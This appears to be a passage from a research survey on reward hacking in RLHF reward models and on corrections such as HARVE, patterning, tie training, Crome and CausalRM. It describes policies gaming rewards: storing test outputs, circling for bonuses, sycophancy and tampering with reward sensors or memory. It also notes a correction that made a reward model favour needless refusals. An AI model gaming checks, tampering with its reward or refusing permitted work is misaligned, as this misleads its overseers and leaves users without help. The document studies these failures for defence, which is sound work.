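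The stopping rule prevented every drop in the simulations. It also stopped many runs that would have kept improving, and the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the type and size of the task. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose systems. The stopping rule doesn't refute this, since it requires a reliable bound on the angle, which is hard to obtain without observing the true reward.

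### Proxies that leave a feature out

A reward model may give no weight to a feature that people care about. In the linear Gaussian model with independent features, this does little harm, because the ignored feature does not change. The outcome is worse when features compete for something scarce, such as the reader's attention.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case. Its example is a content recommender that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The designers value the sum of all four, but their proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100.

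Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As it shifts towards the rewarded features, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. If optimisation continues until diversity and well-being reach 0, revenue and engagement end at 7.1 each and the total falls to 14.1. The proxy weighted revenue and engagement correctly throughout, so the damage comes entirely from its zero weights on diversity and well-being.

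Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles at a fixed point, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could sacrifice a little more of that feature and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. They also give the exact condition under which the total loss can be arbitrarily large, provided an omitted feature can fall far enough. Broadly, the condition is that each further unit of a feature brings less benefit and requires giving up more of the others. One remedy in their model is to revise the proxy at regular intervals as the neglected features become scarce.

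The theorem describes a risk from missing sensitivity, not excessive sensitivity. It applies to language models only to the extent that the features compete. For example, a length limit could make caveats compete with other content, but an answer can become more accurate without becoming less polite.

### Heavy-tailed errors

An earlier example showed that rare answers with inflated scores can dominate a strongly optimised policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if such errors have a heavy tail, no KL penalty rules out a policy with an enormous proxy reward and no real improvement. A heavy tail means that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

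Suppose the reference policy's answers score above t with probability 1/t². A new policy produces these high-scoring answers with probability 10/t and otherwise matches the reference policy. Its average score rises by at least 10 whatever t is, while its KL divergence from the reference policy is roughly (10/t) · log(10t), which approaches zero as t grows. The table compares this with a light tail, where the probability of a score above t is e^(−t).

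| t | Share of answers scoring above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |

In the last row, 99.9% of the answers still come from the original distribution, so the true reward hardly changes if the extreme scores are errors. Replacing the 10 with a larger number makes the gain as large as we like, so increasing the penalty coefficient doesn't help. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

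Uneven sensitivity in the usual sense does not produce this failure, which depends on how often the most extreme errors occur. A coefficient per standard deviation contains almost no information about that. A weighted sum of jointly normal features is normal, and therefore light-tailed, no matter how wrong the weights are. A heavy-tailed error stays heavy-tailed even when shrunk to a thousandth of its size.

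The shape of the tail also determines how bad the outcome is. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. That analysis assumes that the error is independent of the goal, an assumption that *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops. When the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, raising the threshold for the proxy still raises the goal without limit, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases tends to zero. Optimisation may therefore still be helping when the correlation is weak among a policy's highest-scoring answers.

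Their heavy-tailed example has a much worse outcome. The goal's value is never negative and averages 1, and large errors tend to occur where it is low. Among cases with a proxy above 100, the average goal value is about 0.01 with the heavier-tailed error and 0.0001 with the lighter-tailed one. The lighter tail gives the worse result because, in this construction, it ties large errors to even lower values of the goal. The harm therefore depends on how the error and the goal are related, as well as on the error's tail.

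Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with both models and 16,000 texts written by a Llama model with Starling. The scores were approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random sequences, which were ambiguous. They also searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would raise the average score by only 0.026, very little for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats.

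These results suggest light tails, but sampling rarely reaches the extremes and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. A light-tailed score also doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed. Even with a heavy tail, training might never find the catastrophic policies, because many other kinds of policy also have a high penalised reward. The theorem therefore shows that a KL penalty can fail to prevent catastrophic policies, but there is little evidence so far that this happens when policies are trained on reward models.

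### Tampering and incomplete tests

Some reward hacking occurs without a learned reward model. In a well-known case that Skalse and colleagues cite, people specified the reward for a boat racing game by hand, and the boat went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. The reward for writing code often depends on unit tests, which check a program's output on particular inputs. A program that stores the expected outputs can pass them all. Checks on mathematical answers usually don't cover the reasoning, so an invalid argument that reaches the right number earns full reward.

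We could describe a test suite as a proxy that gives zero weight to untested behaviour, and the analysis of omitted features would then apply. But the suite contains nothing like a network that has learned to overvalue length, so the fix would be better coverage rather than balancing preference data or editing a reward model's weights.

Uneven sensitivity has even less to do with reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts the process that produces the score, for instance by altering a sensor or the memory that stores the reward. The score then no longer depends on the quality of the work in the usual way, so even perfect weights offer no protection. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They note that a reward could in principle penalise it if the description of the situation included the tampering's effects, but a reward model that receives only a prompt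 and an answer lacks that information.

### Flat rewards and useful errors

Making a reward model less sensitive might reduce the harm from mistaken weights, but it can also slow training by lowering the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores among a policy's own answers to a prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that when this variance is low, reinforcement learning improves the policy slowly, however accurate the reward model's rankings are, because the gradient nearly vanishes when all likely answers score about the same. The paper's lower bound on training time is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises the bound tenfold.

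To test this, they used ArmoRM as the gold reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on six proxies. Five were ordinary reward models that differed in their training data. The sixth ranked every pair of answers exactly as the gold reward did, but with much smaller gaps between likely answers. Its reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others, and it improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect proxies worked better than training on the gold reward directly. With longer training, the gold reward of policies trained on the imperfect proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

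After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly a result of the experiment's design, since one of only six reward models combined perfect accuracy with low variance. High variance isn't sufficient either. In a separate test with public reward models, the highest-variance model produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the largest rise in gold reward.

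The result does not justify keeping a mistaken weight to preserve variance. In the earlier proxy, 0.3q + 0.9s, q is quality and s is length. Removing the length term cuts the variance from 0.90 to 0.09, but under the linear Gaussian model quality still rises by 0.3/β. Multiplying the remaining scores by 3.2 restores the variance and makes quality rise 3.2 times as much at the same β. Rescaling helps less when a reward model separates answers well on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

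Individual errors can also help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study how gradient training shifts probability between answers. In the simplest case of their model, an answer's logit (the number that determines its probability) changes at the rate

probability × (score − average score).

A mediocre but common answer can therefore gain probability faster than an excellent but rare one. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers are mediocre and score 0.8, 0.1% are excellent and score 1, and the rest score −1, for an average of −0.638. The mediocre answer's logit initially grows about 176 times as fast as the excellent one's, and the policy may keep giving mediocre answers for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores mediocre answers −1 as well, only the excellent answer's logit grows. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily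 large amount of time.

Other errors make little difference. An answer that wrongly scores below the policy's average usually doesn't become more likely, and an answer that the policy almost never writes has little effect on training over a limited period. By contrast, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a rare answer common if its score is high enough. The proofs assume a single prompt and a policy much simpler than a language model, but an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B supports the claim about mediocre answers. The model had to follow two instructions at once. When one was much easier, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that followed both led it to learn both.

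Shang and colleagues used these ideas to build a measure of accuracy that excludes errors that are probably harmless. Across 13 reward models and four policies, this measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

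## How well can a reward model's sensitivity be corrected?

Developers can make a reward model much less sensitive to simple features such as length, formatting and hedging, often while losing less than two points of accuracy on general benchmarks. Sycophancy is harder to correct, because the user is sometimes right. Few studies train a policy with the corrected reward model to see how its behavior changes. Most test the correction only on pairs of answers or with best-of-n sampling, and CausalRM is the only new reward model below with results from reinforcement learning.

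### Editing the trained model

A reward model's score is linear in its final hidden state, r = w · h, so a developer can reduce the score's sensitivity to a direction by changing w alone, without training. HARVE, by Liu and colleagues, does this for the flaws in RewardHackBench. For each reward model, they picked the three or four kinds of legal flaw on which it did worst, each with about 20 training pairs. They kept the pairs in which the flawed answer scored higher and averaged the shift in h from the good answer to the flawed one to get one direction per kind of flaw. Some of these averages use only three pairs.

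The directions overlap, so HARVE finds perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space and makes them the columns of a matrix U. The matrix P = UUᵀ projects any vector onto that space, and the edited weights are

w_new = w − αPw.

Suppose w = (2, 1) and the only flaw direction is (0, 1). With α = 1, the new weights are (2, 0), so the reward no longer depends on the flaw direction. Raising α to 1.25 gives (2, −0.25), and the model penalises what it used to reward. In general, the edit multiplies the sensitivity to each flaw direction by 1 − α, so any α above 1 reverses it. Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each of their eight reward models, with values from 1.10 to 2.50, so HARVE as tested reversed the sensitivity in all eight. For RM-Mistral-7B, where α was 2.50, the reversed sensitivity is 1.5 times as large as the original.

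The reported average gains are 21.1 points on the targeted flaws and 2.4 points on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. The results listed for individual models average higher, at 24.0 and 5.3 points. The median gain on RM-Bench was 3.7 points, but RM-Mistral-7B gained 20.7. Accuracy on the other flaws rose by one point on average but fell by up to 1.9 points for three models. Some scores within RM-Bench changed much more. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B rose from 32% to 64% on chat but fell from 36% to 29% on mathematics.

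Fine-tuning on the same pairs, mixed with general preference data, raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by only about 7 points. It used fewer than 1,000 pairs and left the reward head unchanged, so more thorough fine-tuning might do better. Liu and colleagues also looked at RM-Bench accuracy when choosing α, so the gain on that benchmark is a somewhat optimistic estimate. They did not train a policy with any of the edited reward models.

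They argue that style and flaw-specific features interact, because removing the two parts of a flaw direction separately changed accuracy by −0.8 and +5.3 points, while removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. This result may have a simpler explanation. Because the head is linear, the effects of the two partial removals on the average score gap add up exactly to the effect of the full removal, for a single direction. Accuracy can still rise by more than the sum of the partial effects, because a pair counts as correct only once its gap changes sign.

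### Biases that resist a linear correction

Fein and colleagues use the same algebra for features chosen in advance. They subtract from h its component along a unit vector v, such as their direction for length or hedging. With a linear head, this is the same as replacing w with w − (w · v)v, which is HARVE's edit with one direction and α = 1. The table shows the two biases before and after the correction.

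| Reward model | Effect of padding on accuracy, before | After | Accuracy lost to hedging, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 points | +0.8 | 9.4 points | −3.6 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 22.6 | 0.5 |

Without its preference for length, DeBERTa picked the correct answer only 46% to 47% of the time, so its choices on these questions had relied on little besides length. The hedging correction worked better. Before the correction, Skywork V2 Llama 8B scored the direct version of a correct MMLU answer above the hedged version almost every time. Afterwards, it did so for 65% of the questions it got right and 34% of those it got wrong. Removing the constant penalty on hedging revealed a more sensible preference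 that depends on whether the model can recognise the correct answer.

The correction for answer position had mixed results. In mathematics, it cut the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa, but only from 17.2 to 16.0 for Skywork V2 Qwen 0.6B.

For sycophancy, the correction removed useful agreement along with harmful agreement. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it lowered Skywork V2 Qwen 8B's acceptance of wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0% on questions the model could answer unaided. On questions the model could not answer unaided, its acceptance of right suggestions fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. AllenAI's model did worse on mathematics, where its acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89% and its acceptance of right ones fell from 96% to 28%.

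Fein and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier could use the hidden state to distinguish right agreement from wrong agreement. They measured how often it ranked an example of one kind above an example of the other, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.49 to 0.77, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for distinguishing long answers from short ones. If both kinds of agreement lie along the same direction, removing that direction reduces sensitivity to both. Sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models was also harder to isolate than sensitivity to length, with scores of 0.66 to 0.85.

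A correction can also be too strong. Removing the directions linked to stated confidence raised the correlation between the confidence label a model preferred and its ability to answer from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork V2 Qwen 8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork V2 Llama 8B. With α = 1.5, the correlation fell almost to zero in both models.

The corrections hardly changed general accuracy. On RewardBench 2, the five models averaged 70.1% before any correction and 69.3% after the length, position and hedging corrections together. The reward scores changed much more. For one Skywork model, the average gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank from 20.2 to 5.0 points. With β fixed, smaller gaps mean weaker optimisation, which might by itself explain any improvement in the policy.

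Fein and colleagues did not train a policy either, but they tested the length correction with best-of-64. It reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score among answers to the same open-ended prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. On school mathematics, the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, with almost all of the gain coming from DeBERTa. They also tried an earlier calibration method by Huang and colleagues, which is designed to remove the correlation between length and score across all prompts combined. It reduced that correlation from 0.32 to 0.04, but the correlation within prompts, which is the one that matters for optimisation, stayed at 0.12.

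### Reweighting the training pairs

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues correct the data and train the reward model again. They first train it normally, then sample many slightly different networks around the result by adding noise to further training steps. For each sampled network, they record the loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard comparisons. If networks with a lower loss on a particular pair also tend to have a lower loss on the hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve hard accuracy. They call the predicted effect the pair's susceptibility:

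χ = −Cov(loss on the benchmark comparisons, loss on the pair − average training loss).

The researchers then choose a target, here to raise the loss on easy comparisons and lower it on normal and hard ones. The pseudo-inverse of the matrix of susceptibilities gives the smallest change in weights that should achieve the target, as long as effects stay proportional to the changes. The resulting weights are negative for 5.3% of the pairs, and the researchers swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs.

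For the Gemma 2 9B baseline, hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and easy accuracy fell by 14.0. Normal accuracy fell by 1.5 points, overall RM-Bench accuracy by 0.4 and RewardBench 2 accuracy by 1.4. These are averages over five training runs. A simpler scheme that set the weights by length alone overcorrected, leaving hard accuracy above easy accuracy, and lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy more.

The evidence comes only from benchmark pairs, and the researchers used RM-Bench both to determine the weights and to measure their success. RewardBench 2 is a better check, but they consulted it when choosing the target. The same weights also raised hard accuracy in other Gemma 2 models, by 16.0 points with 2 billion parameters and 13.6 with 27 billion, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Reusing the weights saves computation because estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's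 B200 chips.

SteerRM (Sun and colleagues, 2026), which Wang and colleagues use for comparison, needs no retraining. It finds formatting features in a sparse autoencoder and suppresses them whenever the reward model scores an answer. With features taken from separate examples, its best result was a gain of 10.3 points on hard comparisons and a loss of 5.5 on easy ones. The best gain rose to 13.2 points when the features came from RM-Bench itself, as patterning's target does.

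### When lower accuracy is the intended effect

In RM-Bench's easy comparisons, the correct answer also has the richer style, so a preference for style raises the reward model's accuracy. Suppose correctness adds an average of 0.5 standard deviations to the correct answer's lead and the richer style adds 0.7. If leads are normally distributed, accuracy is 88% on easy comparisons, 69% on normal ones and 42% on hard ones, close to the Gemma baseline. Removing only the preference for style would bring all three to 69%, so a perfect correction would lower easy accuracy by 19 points.

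The two responses in a normal comparison have the same style, so a drop in accuracy there means the reward model has become worse at judging content. If accuracy on easy comparisons falls well below accuracy on hard ones, the model has started to penalise the richer style. The table applies these tests to patterning.

| Category | Easy, before and after | Normal, before and after | Hard, before and after |
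|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5%, 65.5% | 73.2%, 74.3% | 29.9%, 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0%, 73.2% | 52.2%, 52.9% | 29.1%, 29.4% |
| Mathematics | 88.7%, 77.3% | 60.6%, 58.4% | 21.4%, 35.2% |
| Harmful requests, to refuse | 99.1%, 92.8% | 98.6%, 99.4% | 96.9%, 99.8% |
| Harmless requests, to answer | 96.3%, 52.2% | 92.2%, 75.4% | 74.9%, 89.1% |

In chat, the 25-point fall in accuracy on easy comparisons is a sign of good correction, because easy and hard accuracy are now equal and normal accuracy has not fallen. Results on code did not change. On harmless requests, patterning overcorrected and made the reward model worse, because it now often scores a refusal above a helpful answer.

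Wang and colleagues traced much of this damage to 2,112 training pairs in which people preferred a full answer to a much shorter refusal. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27 and reversed 27% of them. When the researchers reset the pairs' weights to 1, the drop on normal comparisons for harmless requests shrank from 16.8 to 4.5 points, and the overall gain on hard comparisons remained. A more detailed target, with separate goals for each category, also avoided most of the damage. It raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 10.2 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

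A small drop in a reward model's score on a general benchmark can also mean that the correction worked. A spurious feature that accompanies quality helps predict it, so a model that ignores the feature predicts less accurately, as in the earlier example with a noisy measurement of quality. To tell such a drop from real damage, a developer needs pairs in which the worse response has more of the feature.

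### Adding ties

Tie training adds pairs of equally good answers that differ only in spurious features. For a tie whose two answers differ in score by m, the loss is

−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is lowest when m = 0. Ties give the reward model no reason to prefer either answer, so they push the spurious weight towards zero.

We can add ties to the earlier formula for the weights on a core feature c and a spurious feature s. With λ ties per ordinary comparison and an average squared difference of T in the spurious feature within ties, the spurious weight becomes

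w_s = 2(Σ_cc μ_s − Σ_cs μ_c) / (Σ_cc(Σ_ss + λT) − Σ_cs²).

Ties increase the denominator and leave the numerator unchanged, so they shrink the spurious weight but never eliminate it. In the earlier case with only a mean difference, adding one tie per comparison with T = 1 reduces the weight from 0.20 to 0.10, and adding four reduces it to 0.04. The weight on the core feature stays at 0.40. Ties also shrink negative weights, so they could reduce a length penalty caused by removing too many long winners.

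In their work on selective tie learning, Moya and colleagues show that some ties help much more than others. The gradient of the tie loss is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the gap between the two answers' scores, so a tie whose answers already score equally has no effect. They therefore select the ties with the largest gaps, which requires only scoring the candidates.

They tested this by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO on two tasks and then evaluating it with the spurious correlations reversed. The policy chose the better hotel 92.1% of the time with 500 selected ties, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. In the other task, where the safer answer usually contained more emoji during training, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. Both tests measured which of two options the policy preferred, not the quality of the text it wrote. In a separate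 test with a small reward model on artificial data, accuracy was about 7.5 points higher with 500 selected ties than with random ones.

In both language tasks, the researchers knew which features were spurious and could change them without affecting quality. This is harder to do with ordinary preference data. For example, to create a tied pair that differs in length, someone has to lengthen an answer without making it more or less useful.

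### Counterfactual pairs

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) presents Crome, a method that doesn't require a list of the spurious features. A language model first identifies which qualities matter for a question, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of these qualities. Training on the resulting pairs teaches the reward model to respond to that quality.

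Crome also creates ties by pairing two existing answers with an unrelated question. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so the reward model should score them equally, however much they differ in style. Training minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus the tie loss.

A reward model could satisfy all of these ties and still reward length in relevant answers. For example, a model that computed relevance × (quality + length) would score all irrelevant answers equally, but length would still raise the scores of relevant ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether training prevents this.

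The table compares Crome on RewardBench with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also uses answers taken out of context. The difficult chat category includes LLMBar pairs, in which the worse answer can be more polished.

| Base model | Average: ordinary, RRM, Crome | Difficult chat: ordinary, RRM, Crome |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1%, 83.5%, 85.5% | 58.9%, 69.2%, 65.8% |
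| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7%, 78.2%, 80.8% | 46.3%, 59.7%, 58.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65.5%, 67.0%, 72.5% | 38.3%, 49.3%, 53.6% |

Crome had the best average for every base model. But on difficult chat, the category that best tests resistance to polished writing, RRM scored higher with the two larger models. Crome's biggest advantage over RRM with those models was in safety, at 10.9 points with Gemma 2 9B. The rewritten answers may have improved the reward model's scoring of safety without making it less sensitive to style. On ordinary chat, Crome scored up to 1.5 points lower than the standard reward model.

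Another benchmark, reWordBench, rewords RewardBench's pairs without changing their meaning. For Gemma 2 9B reward models that compare two answers directly, accuracy fell by 19.8% with Crome and 21.5% with RRM. Crome was therefore only slightly less sensitive to rewording, and most of its lead on the reworded pairs came from its higher accuracy on the original pairs.

Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome with best-of-n selection but did not train a policy. With 32 answers per prompt, GPT-4 preferred the answer Crome chose in 45% of cases and the answer the ordinary reward model chose in 22%, and the rest were ties.

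### Separate causal and non-causal representations

CausalRM, from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, changes the network as well as the objective. It splits the hidden state h into two smaller representations, one for causal features and one for non-causal features. The reward head receives only the causal part. A second head is trained to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while the representation is trained to make that prediction fail. A decoder has to reconstruct h from both parts, so that training can't simply discard information. A penalty limits how much information the causal part contains.

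This objective doesn't specify which features are causal. If length predicts the labels, the second head can use it, so training pushes length out of the non-causal part and towards the part that determines the reward. The limit on information may counteract this, but the objective doesn't guarantee that it will.

The experiments are nevertheless encouraging. In one test, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. Choosing the answer with the phrase, and guessing when both or neither had it, would predict 80% of the training labels. On test pairs where the phrase was uninformative, an ordinary reward model trained on these data was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on clean data, while CausalRM lost only 1.7 points. The paper describes this as a test of sycophancy, but the phrase has little to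 do with agreeing with a user's mistake.

The researchers also used PPO to train policies against CausalRM, against an ordinary reward model, and against reward models from two earlier methods that change how the network represents answers. The table shows results on mathematics problems similar to the training data. The policy's accuracy before PPO was 66.9%.

| Reward model | Its accuracy on pairs | Policy's accuracy after PPO |
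|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM was only 1.8 points less accurate than the ordinary reward model on pairs, but the policy trained with it ended up almost 20 points worse. InfoRM's predicted reward kept rising as the policy's accuracy fell. Testing the corrections only on pairs would have given a developer little warning of this, which is a good reason to be cautious about HARVE, patterning and Crome.

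CausalRM also did best in dialogue, where a judge model preferred its policy in 55% of comparisons and the ordinary reward model's policy in 12%. CausalRM was slightly less accurate on pairs than the ordinary reward model, by 1.8 points on the harder of the two mathematics test sets and by at most 0.6 points on two others.

### Correcting the reward during optimisation

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and adjust its scores. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest adjustment that stops optimisation from increasing sycophancy. When the user is wrong, optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by the earlier ratio m₁/m₀, with m₁ for agreeing answers and m₀ for correcting ones. Subtracting a penalty κ from the score of every agreeing answer divides m₁ by exp(κ/β). The odds therefore stay at their original level when

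κ = β log(m₁/m₀),

and no penalty is necessary if m₁ is smaller than m₀.

We can show that this is the smallest adjustment by splitting the KL divergence from the unpenalised optimal policy into two parts. One depends only on how often the policy agrees, and the other on how it distributes probability within the agreeing answers and within the correcting ones. The penalty lowers the reward of all agreeing answers equally, so the second part stays at zero. It changes how often the policy agrees only as much as the constraint requires.

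The right penalty depends on β. In the earlier example where 1% of corrections were excellent, agreeing answers scored 0.95 points higher on average. The right penalty in that example is 0.79 at β = 2, 0.09 at β = 1 and zero at β = 0.5, so a fixed penalty of 0.95 would be too large in all three cases.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in an experiment, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. To use it, developers would need to recognise both the user's mistakes and the answers that agree with them. The penalty only keeps sycophancy at the reference policy's level, so it wouldn't fix a policy that was sycophantic from the start.

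Ensembles combine the scores of several reward models, usually by taking the average or the minimum. They help most with errors that only one model makes. If one of five models scores an odd phrase 10 points too high, the average is 2 points too high and the minimum is usually unaffected. Ensembles don't remove errors that the models share. If each model's error has variance 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of five models has an error variance of 0.6, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5.

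Reward models in an ensemble are likely to share errors if they start from the same pretrained network, because they begin with the same representation of each answer and usually learn from the same preference pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles work better when their members are pretrained separately, but still don't eliminate reward hacking. Separate pretraining can't help with a bias that every member learns from the labels. For example, Fein and colleagues tested five reward models and found that all of them penalised hedged correct answers, so averaging their scores would preserve that penalty.

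## Does correcting one feature shift the exploitation to another?

Correcting one feature can lead a policy to exploit another. The clearest evidence is a training experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, in which a length penalty made answers shorter but also left the policy slightly more confident and much less accurate on factual questions. They call this shift in exploitation reward bias substitution, and prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot rule it out. It is still unclear how common the shift is, and whether the policy in the experiment was earning its reward through confidence.

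### Removing one bonus can strengthen another

A typical correction starts with a fixed set of answers. The developer estimates the reward model's linear reliance on a feature, say length, and subtracts that contribution from every score:

corrected score = r − g_length × length

On those same answers, the reliance on length is now exactly zero, and the coefficients of the other listed features stay the same. The correction will therefore always pass a test on the answers the developer used to fit it. But the policy trains on its own answers, where the features may be correlated differently.

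Suppose longer answers from the reference policy tend to be better (a correlation of 0.5) and less confident (−0.5), while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The true reward is quality alone, but the reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of length, confidence or quality. The table shows how much optimisation changes each feature under the linear Gaussian model, in units of 1/β standard deviations. The last column gives the gain in quality as a share of the largest gain possible at the same KL divergence.

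| Bonus removed | Length | Confidence | Quality | Share of best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 87% |
| Length | 0 | 1 | 1 | 71% |
| Confidence | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 87% |
| Both | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Removing the length bonus doubles the rise in confidence, although the weight on confidence hasn't changed. The bonus had limited the rise in confidence by favouring longer answers, which were more hedged. It had also raised quality, so quality now improves less. If longer answers were more confident instead, removing the bonus would make the policy less confident.

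Some training methods add to the effect by dividing the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. In the example, removing length lowers the standard deviation from 1.73 to 1.41, so dividing by it would make the remaining weights 22% stronger than before.

The fitted correction can also be wrong for the policy's new answers. The earlier reward model adds one point per 100 words up to 300 words and nothing after that, so a correction fitted on answers of 100 to 300 words subtracts one point per 100 words. If the policy writes answers of 300 to 500 words, every extra 100 words lowers the corrected reward by one point, including words used for helpful caveats.

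Lamparth and colleagues give a similar example, in which the reward model's score is a curved function of the corrected feature. When they fitted the correction on typical answers, the estimated coefficient was 1.0 and the correction lowered the true reward. When they fitted it on answers 1.5 standard deviations lower on that feature, the coefficient was −1.4 and the correction raised the true reward. The reward model and starting policy were the same in both cases.

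### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing the optimal policy for the original reward model with the optimal policy for the corrected one, at the same β. The outcome depends on the true reward and on the spurious features the correction did not target.

| Change in true reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
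|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

With real data, they ignore changes within the margin of error. The definition of substitution is broad because it counts changes in either direction. For example, a length correction that improved answers and also made them less flattering would be a contaminated success. An outcome can also count as harmful substitution even if the second feature didn't cause the loss of true reward.

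Their main theorem is that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the set. Such scores include ranking accuracy, win rates and regression coefficients.

The proof constructs four situations that look identical on the fixed answers. It uses three features, which we call length, confidence and quality. As in the example above, the true reward is quality, the reward model adds up all three features, and the correction removes length. The features are independent in the fixed answers, and the situations differ only in how length correlates with the other two in the starting policy's answers. For the third row, the proof allows a range of small positive correlations, and the table uses 0.1.

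| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome | Share of best gain, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5/β | Success | 35%, 71% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5/β | +0.5/β | Contaminated success | 29%, 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5/β | −0.1/β | Harmful substitution | 54%, 71% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5/β | Overcorrection | 75%, 71% |

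The fixed answers, their scores and their true rewards are the same in every row, so any test on them gives the same result. The outcomes differ because the starting policies differ, and the fixed answers contain no information about those policies.

The third row is an odd example of substitution. Confidence falls, so the policy exploits it less than before. The loss of true reward also becomes a gain if we compare the policies at the same KL divergence instead of the same β. The theorem doesn't depend on this example, though. With the correlations from the first example (−0.5 and 0.5), confidence rises, the share of the best gain falls from 87% to 71%, and the fixed answers still look the same.

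A more important limitation is that the fixed answers come from a different distribution than the starting policy's answers. If a developer samples answers from the starting policy and knows β, they can reweight those answers by exp(r/β) and estimate each outcome without training. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible, but warn that the estimate is unreliable when the optimised policy favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used this method on the starting policies' answers and correctly predicted the direction of all 20 feature changes.

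The theorem shows that ordinary benchmarks can fail, but not how often they do, so it doesn't make them useless. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues that trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with policy performance under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. A benchmark can therefore be a fair guide to which reward model is better and still miss the side effects of a particular correction.

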